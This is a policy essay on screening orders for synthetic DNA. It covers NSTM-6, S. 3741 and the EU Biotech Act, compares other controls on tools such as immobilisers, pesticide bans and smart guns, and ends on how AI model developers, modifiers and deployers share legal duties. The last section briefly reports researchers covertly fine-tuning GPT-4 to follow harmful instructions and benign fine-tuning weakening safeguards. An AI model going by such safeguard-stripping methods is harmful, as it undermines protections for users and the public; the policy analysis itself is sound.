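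Software first compares the order with databases of genetic material. If it finds a "sequence of concern", a stretch linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, a human expert reviews the order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that, under the industry's main protocol, the expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent American, British, international and industry standards and finds that they agree on the main points. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, when an order contains a sequence of concern, ask whether the customer and the intended use are legitimate.

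Screening acts as a gate on access to synthetic DNA, and the supplier has more information than a pharmacist at a counter. It sees the whole product, has time to ask questions, and can look up most of its customers, which are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories. The hard part is deciding which sequences are dangerous. In 2010 a study by the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Screening has therefore relied mainly on lists of known threats.

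### From an industry protocol to a funding condition

Suppliers began screening before any government asked them to. In 2002 researchers in New York State made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA by post, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and reported that many suppliers did not check their orders. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

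In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method that would automatically compare orders with a preselected list, which they would keep updating, without human review. Critics called it less effective than what many companies were already doing, and the two companies withdrew it by September. In November they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review, customer checks and written records kept for eight years. The episode showed how competition can weaken a voluntary check, because expert review is expensive and a company that skips it can charge less.

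The US health department issued guidance in 2010 that largely matched the IGSC protocol. It was not binding, and according to Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, the industry continued to govern itself through the consortium. According to Epstein and colleagues, a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers followed the guidance anyway. It added that scientists with federal grants bought much of the DNA sold in the United States, so the government could pressure suppliers by telling its grantees where to buy. A federal advisory board had recommended this in 2006.

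President Biden's 2023 order on artificial intelligence called for a screening framework, and the White House science office (OSTP) published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024. ("Nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA.) Starting on 26 April 2025, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers would vouch for their own compliance because the government had not yet set up a way to verify it.

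President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May he ordered agencies to "revise or replace" the screening framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The agencies had 90 days to do this but took 18 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues found that some academic researchers did not know which rules applied to them.

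### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that also works on biological risks, sets out its terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

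- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the software and the suppliers by posing as a malicious customer. The testing is the main advance on 2024, when suppliers only had to declare that they complied. Companies that run verified screening software will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

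The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. New York wants a similar block in 3D printers, but a synthesiser, unlike a 3D printer, receives the design itself.

The new requirement does not apply to existing benchtop machines. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article based on *Science*'s coverage, that this concerns Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins but does not require them to. Coverage will therefore grow only as laboratories replace their machines, just as immobilisers spread only as people replaced their cars.

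A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because compliance is tied to federal payments, a false statement about compliance can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

These penalties make NSTM-6 an unusual mixture, a user-level rule meant to create demand for a gate. They fall mainly on the buyer, since a supplier that never applies for certification breaks no rule and only loses federally funded customers. This approach let the White House act without Congress, but it also limits the policy to people who take federal money.

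The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. That timetable depends on NIST, which must write the standards and verify the software before many suppliers can be certified. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time without certain funding. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security still had not produced the specifications and tests required by the 2023 order when Trump revoked it. If NIST is late again, grantees could have few certified suppliers to buy from, and the government would probably have to postpone the deadline.

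### Buyers without federal money

Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from any provider. NTI notes that the policy "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders" but gives no means of enforcing this. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of DNA orders not bound by the policy could be larger, because drug companies are among the biggest buyers.

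Some of these orders will be screened anyway. A supplier that serves both groups may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will have this effect. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Because attackers are unlikely to be typical buyers, a rule that covers three-quarters of research could cover a much smaller share of the risk.

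Congress could close the gap by putting the duty on suppliers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would give the Commerce Department a year to write regulations for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. Suppliers would have to screen orders and verify that customers are legitimate. Auditors would check their work and send test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem, after which the attorney general could sue for damages of up to $500,000 from an individual or $750,000 from a company.

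Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, who come from different parties, introduced S. 3741, and the House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants sponsors to merge the two and extend the duty to sales abroad, which S. 3741 does not cover. It hopes for a law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends, so members would have to introduce the merged version in the new one.

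States have also tried to set rules. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have certified suppliers and fined uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it after a trade group argued for federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws. California passed a law in 2022 that requires its state university system to write purchasing guidance favouring suppliers with safeguards. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists two later proposals to require screening, a New York bill from January 2025 and AB 1864, which the Californian legislator Marc Berman introduced in February 2026.

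The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, is closer to the Senate bill than to NSTM-6. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders, and member states would carry out audits. Britain's October 2024 guidance covers both suppliers and users but is voluntary.

| | Who carries the duty | Buyers covered | Penalty | Status |
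|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 (US) | Federal grantees | Federally funded | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion | Full force in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 (US) | Suppliers and machine makers | All in the US | Damages up to $750,000 | Bill |
| Biotech Act (EU) | Suppliers and machine makers | All in the EU | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue | Proposal, adoption expected in 2027 |
| 2024 guidance (UK) | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | All in the UK | None | Published |

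The European penalty would be much heavier for a large company. A supplier with annual revenue of $300 million could owe $15 million, 20 times the maximum in the Senate bill.

National rules may also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. They think a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell there. That assumes many foreign companies would screen all their customers, not just the American ones. Some already do, though no law requires it. China has no national rules on screening, but the large Chinese supplier BGI belongs to the IGSC.

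The rest of the market is harder to influence. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have a screening system that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Still, controlling suppliers works best when there are few of them, as the 1995 closure of two drug-precursor suppliers suggested, and the DNA trade is spread across far more companies than the precursor trade was.

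### Why suppliers asked for a mandate

Large DNA suppliers have asked for regulation, whereas gun dealers fought New Jersey's smart-gun rules. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the companies that endorsed S. 3741. Competition is probably the main reason. According to the preamble to NSTM-6, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. A mandate would make every competitor pay for screening, which takes up a growing share of the cost of an order because the price of synthetic DNA has fallen steadily while expert reviewers have not become cheaper.

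Epstein and colleagues write that suppliers also all know a disaster traced to synthetic DNA would damage their future market, even for companies that had screened carefully. Clear rules could protect companies that followed them from liability, and suppliers wanted to influence the rules while they still could. The companies that formed the 2006 consortium worried that Congress had drafted a 2004 smallpox law so broadly that a supplier might unknowingly help a customer commit a serious crime.

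Large suppliers also have a self-interested motive. They can spread the cost of compliance over many orders, so a mandate could drive out smaller rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn of this and suggest that clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would reduce the danger. Free screening tools also help, such as those from SecureDNA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Aclid, another supporter of the bill, works on screening, so it could gain customers from a mandate.

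Demand for a mandate has spread beyond the industry. On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for compulsory screening and recordkeeping, as the biotechnology trade publication GEN reported in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins give the usual reason for urgency, which is that AI can now help with nearly every stage of developing a biological weapon, while DNA synthesis remains the point where a digital design becomes physical material. AI companies therefore have an interest in screening by DNA suppliers, because it still works if an AI model has helped someone it should have refused.

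### What screening costs, and what it would have to prevent

Lawful customers face higher prices, delays and some loss of privacy because of screening. A flagged order may lead to questions about a project that a company wants to keep secret, and under NSTM-6 it may also lead to a report to the FBI. Esvelt expects the policy to add greatly to the work of universities' biosafety officers. In 2020 the health department asked the public whether and how it should change its 2010 guidance. Commenters said that screening had become expensive because following up orders took expert staff, and that a government database of sequences would be one of the best ways to lower the cost.

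Better design can reduce some of these burdens. SecureDNA encrypts both the customer's order and the database before comparing them, so the company running the check does not see the customer's design. This answers part of the privacy objection to remote checks on 3D printers. S. 3741 would let suppliers offer faster review to universities with a good record and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. But in 2010 the health department declined to recommend an appeals process for refused customers, because companies can already turn down orders for many reasons.

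Whether the benefits justify the costs depends almost entirely on how likely an attack is. Suppose that screening costs everyone involved $50 million a year and that an engineered epidemic would do $500 billion of damage. (Both numbers are invented.) Screening then pays for itself if it cuts the annual chance of an epidemic by at least

50 million ÷ 500 billion = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100 a year should support a system that stops just 1 per cent of attempts. Someone who puts it at one in 100,000 should reject even a perfect one.

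Experts disagree about whether the danger is serious. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that regards screening requirements as largely for show, because laboratories already have safety committees and funding rules. Sceptics have argued that making a working pathogen takes practical skill that a DNA sequence doesn't provide. A second group fears that AI tools are making that skill less necessary and wants screening everywhere. A third cares less about the size of the risk and values screening because it protects the industry. NSTM-6 fits the third view fairly well, since its heaviest demands fall on companies that already screen.

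### Evidence in the absence of an attack

No attack has tested the system, but this is very little evidence that screening works, because a rare event can fail to happen for a long time by luck. The IGSC has existed for 17 years. If the chance of an attack were p each year, the chance of 17 years without one would be (1 − p)¹⁷, which falls below 5 per cent only when p is greater than about 0.16. The record is therefore compatible with any annual risk from zero to about 16 per cent. If screening had halved an annual risk of 2 per cent, the effect would be too small to detect in this record.

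Evidence has to come from the parts of the formula that researchers can measure. Test orders measure how often a check works when it is present. Epstein and colleagues review several independent tests, which have found screening incomplete. NIST's testing could provide regular figures, especially if the agency sent comparable orders to the same suppliers before and after October 2027. Uncertified suppliers could serve as a comparison group, although suppliers that apply for certification are probably more careful to begin with.

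Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose goals for 2030 that outsiders could check. Their employer, the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, campaigns for screening. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to go on getting DNA cheaply and easily. If the 90 per cent applied only to the suppliers that screen, then

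0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

or about seven in ten suppliers would have a check that works. Counting suppliers can mislead, though, because a handful of large ones may fill most of the orders. A better measure of coverage would be the share of orders. S. 3741 would require an annual report to Congress on how many suppliers had passed verification, which is a start.

The number of refused orders would be weak evidence on its own that screening works. The pharmacy database blocked hundreds of thousands of purchases of cold medicine while home laboratories multiplied. It would be more useful to know how many flagged orders came from researchers with a good reason, how long those researchers waited, and how many reports led to an investigation that found a problem. Even if none did, screening might still deter people from placing orders. But a long run of false alarms would at least show the burden the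 system imposes.

Publishing the results also carries a risk, because a table of named suppliers and their test scores would help people looking for weak screening more than it would help responsible customers. Monrad and colleagues therefore want disclosures to leave some uncertainty about individual suppliers. NIST could publish overall figures and give the details only to officials and the companies concerned. The public would then have to take more on trust, as it does with the banknote detectors in copiers.

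Monrad and colleagues also concede that technical progress could make screening less dependable than its supporters once hoped, and say they would change their priorities if it did. Screening would therefore need retesting even after a good result in 2027. S. 3741 would require the Commerce Department to review its rules at least every two years, compared with every four years under NSTM-6.

### Licences for people who handle pathogens

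American law regulates users as well. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a pathogen on the government's list of "select agents" needs authorisation. The rule also covers some of the genetic material that a laboratory could use to make one. The 2004 smallpox law punishes unauthorised work on that virus with at least 25 years in prison. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, described a further policy, from July 2026, as holding "researchers, institutions and funders" accountable for evaluating and reporting on high-risk research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

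A licence has an advantage over screening by DNA suppliers because it applies to a pathogen however someone obtained it, whereas screening covers only synthetic DNA. Gronvall makes a similar point about NSTM-6, noting that there are other ways to create dangerous pathogens. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

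Licensing works well for people who want to keep their laboratories, because inspectors know where to find them and institutions with a lot to lose will supervise their staff. It does much less about someone who never applies for a license. A long prison sentence may deter an ordinary criminal, but it probably matters less to a person willing to start an epidemic, and the harm might be irreversible by the time police could act. A supplier's refusal to fill an order does not depend on the buyer fearing punishment. Nobody has measured the two approaches against each other, so the case for adding order screening to licensing rests on this difference in how they work.

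Controls on orders and controls on users also depend on each other. British guidance tells suppliers to ask for proof of legal authorisation when an order contains certain sequences, which they can do only because the law already licenses users. Suppliers' records can in turn help enforce the law. The US health department's 2010 guidance recommended keeping records for eight years because prosecutors have that long to bring charges for illegally possessing a biological agent.

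## Which conditions separated success from failure

Researchers have measured what happened to the harm for six of the controls described so far. They have not done so for the other five because they could not isolate the effect, few tools carry the control yet, or the harm is too rare. The table lists all eleven controls with the closest user-level alternative to each.

| Control | Kind | Measured effect on the harm | Displacement | Cost to lawful users | User-level rival |
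|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car immobilisers | Block | Theft down about 40% | Over a third of the first gain | At most €50 a car | Publicity campaign: no change in owners' habits |
| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka | Removal | All suicides down about a fifth, partly on an existing trend | At most about half | No detectable loss of harvest | Locked boxes: 7% fewer poisonings, possibly chance |
| Closing two precursor suppliers, 1995 | Gate, enforced by closure | Hospital admissions halved | Almost complete in 18 months | Not measured | Arrests: not compared |
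| Pharmacy counter rules | Gate | Laboratories down 36%, drug use unchanged | Imports filled the gap | Identification at every purchase | Arrests: not compared |
| Chinese precursor controls, 2023 | Gate | Overdose deaths down 40%, cause disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Arrests: not compared |
| Crush-resistant OxyContin | Block, then removal | Misuse down about 40%, overdose deaths no lower | About complete, through heroin | Almost none | Compulsory record checks: some fall in misuse |
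| Smart guns | Block | **None measured** | Unknown | Higher price, doubts about reliability | Child-access laws: fewer deaths among the young |
| Copiers that refuse banknotes | Block | **None measured** | Unknown | Rare refusals | Forgery laws: not compared |
| Printer tracking dots | Mark | **None measured** | Unknown | Loss of anonymity | Forgery laws: not compared |
| 3D printers that refuse gun parts | Block | **None, not yet in force** | Unknown | Mistaken refusals, loss of privacy | Bans on printing guns: not measured |
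| DNA order screening | Gate | **None measured** | Unknown | Expense, delay, some loss of privacy | Pathogen licences: not compared |

The same kind of control has produced both good and poor results. One block cut car theft, while another changed which opioid killed people without reducing the number of deaths. The 1995 closures made methamphetamine scarce for a while, but the pharmacy rules did not. Removal has a more consistent record, at least for pesticides. *Addressing the commercial determinants of mental health*, an overview of reviews covering several industries, quotes a review which found that national pesticide bans appeared effective and that the evidence on sales restrictions was less consistent. But Purdue's withdrawal of the old OxyContin tablet was also a removal, so the kind of control cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing similar cases can help explain the rest, although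 none of the pairs below is an exact match.

### Makers' consent and the start date

Immobilisers and smart guns do much the same job. Immobilisers became universal in new Dutch cars within about four years, but the American market has only three smart gun models 24 years after New Jersey passed its mandate.

Carmakers agreed to change their product and the gun trade did not, but the carmakers agreed late and under pressure. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, recounts that American manufacturers in the 1960s and 1970s blamed careless owners for theft. One critic claimed that theft suited them because it raised sales. In 1992 Britain's Home Secretary summoned the manufacturers and threatened to name the models with the worst theft records, and his department published its first Car Theft Index that year. The European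 directive requiring immobilisers followed in 1995. Van Ours and Vollaard note that many manufacturers had by then begun to change their production because they expected a rule. Their consent was therefore partly a result of the regulation. Hyundai and Kia, which faced no such rule in the United States, left the device out.

The start date probably mattered more. Nobody could delay the European rule by holding out, as gun dealers could with New Jersey's. A fixed date also puts the same cost on every manufacturer at once. According to the Australian paper, manufacturers afraid to raise prices alone may welcome a rule that also binds their competitors, as the large DNA suppliers did.

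The same paper recommends increasing pressure gradually, from informal requests through publicity and subsidies to regulation and lawsuits. Britain and the European Union roughly followed that order with immobilisers. New Jersey funded research first but then went straight to banning the ordinary product.

Comparing immobilisers with smart guns cannot isolate the effect of the fixed date, because immobilisers were already on sale when the directive passed and smart guns were not. A deadline for a device that nobody could yet make might have passed without the device appearing. New York's rule on 3D printers will come closest to testing this, although its expert panel can suspend the deadline.

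A mandate also has to set a performance standard for the device. In 2000, thieves stole 29.0 of every 10,000 Australian cars registered after 1991 that had an immobiliser meeting the national standard. The rate was 47.8 for cars with no immobiliser and 52.8 for cars with a substandard one. The comparison is crude because the three groups contained different cars and owners, but a repeat in 2006 again found that cars with substandard immobilisers were stolen no less often than cars with none.

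### Recognising the harmful use

Copiers that refuse banknotes and 3D printers that refuse gun parts both have to recognise what a customer is making. Neither restriction has a measured effect on crime, so they can be compared only on difficulty and burden. Blocking banknotes is much easier and less burdensome because banknotes, unlike gun designs, carry a signal that identifies them.

Other controls fall between the two. Immobilisers and smart guns avoid the problem by checking who is using the machine, not why. A DNA supplier sees the exact sequence but has to decide whether it is dangerous and whether the customer is honest. A pharmacy clerk has less to go on, because a person with a cold and a person buying for a drug laboratory ask for the same packet and can show the same kind of identification. Purchase limits were a poor substitute for recognising which buyers were supplying laboratories.

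Removing a product does not require identifying who would misuse it, because nobody can get it. How much this harms lawful users depends on the substitutes available to them. Sri Lankan farmers and most OxyContin patients had good substitutes, but people with colds did not. Bonvoisin, Utyasheva and colleagues report in *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India* that pesticide bans in several South Asian countries reduced suicides without affecting agricultural output.

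The cases suggest that a control can spare lawful users if the maker or seller can easily tell harmful use from harmless use, or if lawful users lose little when the hazardous version disappears. The printer laws currently meet neither condition well, because recognition is unreliable and a printer that could not make pipe-like shapes would serve lawful users poorly.

### The danger of the substitute

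The sharpest contrast in the table is between pesticides in Sri Lanka and OxyContin. The targeted behaviour fell by 40 to 50 per cent in both cases, but total deaths fell only in Sri Lanka.

The usual explanation is that a suicidal crisis passes and dependence on a drug does not. But the danger of the substitute matters as well as people's readiness to switch. Suppose that a share w of the people who lose the old product turn to another, and that the other is r times as deadly. The share of the prevented deaths that returns is then

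d = w × r

Among Sri Lankan patients treated for pesticide poisoning, the risk of death fell by 67 per cent after the second round of bans, which puts r at about 0.33. If every one of them had switched to another pesticide (w = 1), d would still have been only a third. For OxyContin, the small survey of people in treatment suggests that about 23 per cent moved to heroin, and the annual risk of death was 0.5 per cent for heroin users against 0.15 per cent for recreational users of painkillers:

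0.23 × (0.5 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 0.77

Fewer than one in four users switched, but that was enough to undo about three-quarters of the benefit. Both figures are rough, and the spread of fentanyl later made r much larger.

Sri Lanka succeeded partly because of which products it withdrew. According to Knipe and colleagues, one weedkiller the government withdrew accounted for only 6 per cent of hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning between 2002 and 2008, but 43 per cent of those patients died. Almost any substitute would have been less deadly.

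Many people may switch to another method even when a suicidal crisis is brief. Steeg and colleagues report that after 13 countries made domestic gas less toxic, suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. Such rises were uncommon after pesticide restrictions. Rising unemployment or other causes may explain some of the gas results. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the length of the crisis alone explains the difference between Sri Lanka and the OxyContin case, where the substitute was both appealing and more dangerous.

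### Other suppliers and other countries

The methamphetamine market recovered quickly after the DEA closed suppliers in 1995, which suggests that controls on suppliers last only if few alternatives remain. The fentanyl shock of 2023 doesn't fit that pattern well. Fentanyl producers seemed to have more alternatives than methamphetamine producers did, yet deaths have fallen for almost three years. Either China's action reached much more of the trade than the DEA's did, or something besides precursors has kept deaths down. We can't tell which from these two cases alone.

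The 1995 closures and the pharmacy rules make a better comparison, because they involved the same drug in the same country and came only about ten years apart. The closures affected more than half of the precursor supply, and the drug's price tripled. The pharmacy rules removed perhaps 9 per cent of the drug supply, and neither price nor use changed detectably. The share of supply that a control reaches seems to determine whether it affects users, and the number of remaining suppliers probably determines how long the effect lasts.

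Rules on an artifact work less well when offenders can get it from across a border, but this matters more for some artifacts than others. Buyers from Mississippi drove to Tennessee for cold medicine, and someone who wants unscreened DNA can order it from abroad. Offenders choose their own guns, printers, chemicals and DNA, so they can shop wherever the rule does not apply. A car thief cannot avoid the immobiliser rule this way, because the immobiliser protects a car that its owner has already bought, and the thief has to steal the cars parked where he is. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans fall between these cases. The government could act on imports, and people in a crisis mostly used what was already in the house or village.

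### Old stock

Controls on new products start slowly. If owners replace a product at a steady rate and it lasts L years, coverage after t years is about t ÷ L. With the Dutch figure of 14.5 years for the life of a car, ten years of compulsory immobilisers should cover

10 ÷ 14.5 = 0.69

or 69 per cent of cars. Australia's rule began in July 2001, and by July 2011 immobilisers of the required standard or its equivalent protected 71 per cent of its vehicles. A gun that lasted 50 years would reach only 20 per cent in the same time. During the wait, thieves turn to the unprotected stock. As *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* notes, this can move the risk to owners of cheap old cars, who are less likely to have insurance against theft.

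Governments can shorten the wait for a product rule to take effect by extending it to products already in use. From 1999, Western Australia also required immobilisers in used cars when they changed hands, and for a time it subsidised the cost. One statistical model estimated that this reduced vehicle theft by 8 per cent a year, with most of the fall in joyriding.

Pesticide stocks are used up faster, and South Korea's experience shows a shorter delay. The government stopped new sales of a highly toxic weedkiller in November 2011 and banned it completely in October 2012. It acted because of European regulatory decisions and fears about nerve damage and Parkinson's disease, not suicide. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) modelled monthly deaths from 2004 to 2023. Pesticide suicides were already falling before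 the ban. They did not drop immediately after it, but the decline became steeper over the next three years. The researchers attribute the delay to farmers and shops using up old supplies. Average monthly pesticide suicides fell from 244 before the ban to 81 after it. The model estimates 10,846 fewer pesticide suicides than the earlier trend predicted, a reduction of 48 per cent, but the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to nearly 30,000.

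The average number of suicides by all methods barely changed, from 1,120 a month before the ban to 1,121 after it. Gas poisoning had become much more common, but Kim and colleagues found that this rise began in August 2008, more than three years before the ban, and they see no evidence that people switched methods. The timing shows that the ban did not start the rise, but the ban may still have added to it.

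Old stock therefore changes when a control works more than whether it does.

### Displacement in other crime prevention

Research on crime prevention in general is more encouraging than the drug cases. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations of situational projects, which reduce crime by making it harder or riskier in a particular setting. Those evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the checks, and crime fell beyond the project itself in 27 per cent. Where displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the gains.

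The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating these figures as a general guide, because many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer and most could not compare displacement with the gains. The average also depends on which forms of displacement evaluators checked for. Only 5 per cent of the checks were for crime moving to another time of day or week, and 36 per cent of those found it. Checks for crime moving to another kind of target made up 14 per cent, and 33 per cent of those found it. The forms of displacement that researchers seldom check for may therefore be the more common ones.

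The review carries over well to immobilisers, which are themselves a situational measure, and poorly to drugs, whose users have a lasting need.

### Kraakman's conditions

Legal scholars had asked a similar question about professionals and employers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered when the law should hold someone liable for misconduct that he neither committed nor mainly profited from but could have prevented, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. He gave four conditions for this to work:

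- Penalties that the state can realistically impose do not deter serious misconduct.
- The third party has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The third party can and will prevent it reliably, whatever wrongdoers prefer and whatever else the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get the third party to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Whether a company could reliably prevent misuse largely separates the successes from the failures among the measured cases. Carmakers could prevent hot-wiring regardless of what thieves preferred. Pharmacies could stop a single customer from buying too much but had no influence over imports from Mexico. Purdue controlled its own tablet but not the heroin market. Similarly, copiers can detect misuse at a reasonable cost, unlike 3D printers.

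Copier makers and the first DNA suppliers acted without a statute because they had private motives, while Hyundai and Kia had too little reason of their own to act. Kraakman's reasoning implies that a duty on the maker is less urgent where penalties on users work, which fits the case of children and guns.

His four conditions leave out two problems seen in the cases. A supplier can meet all of them and still push users to something worse, as happened with the reformulated tablet. They also assume a gatekeeper who decides about each new client or transaction, so they offer little guidance on products that people already own.

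### Where rules on users did as well or better

Child-access laws are the clearest case of a user-level rule with better evidence than its artifact-level rival. Much of that gap comes from differences in coverage, though, and smart guns might do better if every home with a gun had one. The evidence for other controls on access to guns is weaker. Steeg and colleagues describe small effects and serious weaknesses in the studies.

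Elsewhere, user-level measures had disappointing results. In Plymouth, England, researchers tried the doors, boots and windows of about 1,000 cars before a publicity campaign on car security and another 1,000 after it. They found 19 per cent of the cars insecure before and 19.2 per cent after. In Sri Lanka, Pearson and colleagues also worried that a locked box might do harm by bringing pesticides into the home from the fields where farmers often kept them. Partly for this reason, they let households put the box outdoors.

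Child-access laws probably did better than the boxes mainly because of who holds the key. It also helps that prosecutors can punish a careless gun owner after an accident, while households in the trial faced no penalty for leaving a box open.

Several controls on tools also depend on rules for users or on how users behave. DNA suppliers can ask for a pathogen licence only because the law requires one, and a tracking dot is useless without police and courts. Even the immobiliser relies on owners to look after their keys. No measured case exists in which regulators removed the user-level rule and kept the control on the tool, so nobody knows how well most of these controls would work alone.

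### Necessary conditions and helpful ones

The cases are too few to support a firm ranking. The comparisons above involve at least seven conditions: makers' consent, a fixed start date, recognition of harmful use, the danger of the substitute, the share of supply reached, borders and old stock. If each is simply present or absent, they can combine in

2⁷ = 128

ways, and there are six measured results. Nor are the cases a random sample. They entered the comparison because somebody had kept records or because the story was well known, and controls that work tend to attract more study. The Australian paper counts 16 studies of immobilisers in four countries, 15 of them favourable, and warns that such studies often compare unlike groups of cars. Smart guns have no studies because hardly anybody owns one. Pesticide research has gaps of its own. Of the nine recent studies that Rubbo and colleagues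 reviewed, only five measured suicides by all methods, and only one had a low risk of bias throughout.

Two conditions still look necessary. First, a control has to reach most of the supply that the harm depends on. The pesticide bans did this, immobilisers eventually did, and the pharmacy rules did not. Second, the substitute must not be so dangerous that w × r reaches 1. This condition follows from arithmetic as much as from evidence. Recognition is probably also necessary for blocks and for gates that judge the use, since without it they either let harmful users through or refuse many lawful ones. That conclusion rests on the pharmacy rules and on reasoning about error rates, because outcomes have not been measured for the clearest contrast, between banknotes and gun parts.

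Manufacturers' consent helps, but regulators can succeed without it if opponents cannot delay the rule. The benefit comes sooner when old products are replaced quickly. International coverage matters a great deal for tools that offenders buy and much less for goods they steal.

The cases cannot separate the effect of a fixed start date from the effect of having a product that already works, because immobilisers had both and smart guns had neither. They also don't show how much of the OxyContin result came from dependence and how much from the danger of heroin. The immobiliser is the best-measured success among the blocks, but it protects a target, while every other block in the table restricts a tool. If that difference explains most of its success, a block on a tool that offenders can replace will be less effective than the Dutch figures suggest, even with willing manufacturers and a fixed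 date.

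## Who carries legal duties for AI models now

Unlike a car, which reaches its driver much as the factory built it, an AI model often passes through several companies, some of which change it. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by the researcher Benjamin Laufer in Fast Company Middle East, gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a general-purpose model, and a software company adapts it to medical notes. If a hospital buys the software, the hospital is the deployer and the doctor is the end user.

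### What each company in the chain can see and change

| | Sees | Can change | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results, known weaknesses | The model, its safeguards, the terms of release | What every customer does with it |
| Downstream modifier | Its own data and purpose | The model's skills and safeguards | How the developer built the original |
| Deployer | Who uses the tool, for which decisions, and what goes wrong | Staff training, human checks, whether to use it at all | Flaws inside the model |
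| End user | Their own intentions | What they ask, and what they do with the answer | Almost everything else |

How much a modifier can change a model depends on how the developer released it. Anyone with the files of an open-weight model can alter it more deeply than a customer who reaches a hosted model over the internet, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). The developer of an open-weight model also has little oversight of what others do to it.

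Hosting doesn't fully solve the problem. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who used OpenAI's own service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and others who found that further training on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Further training is also cheap. The methods they review for improving a model typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

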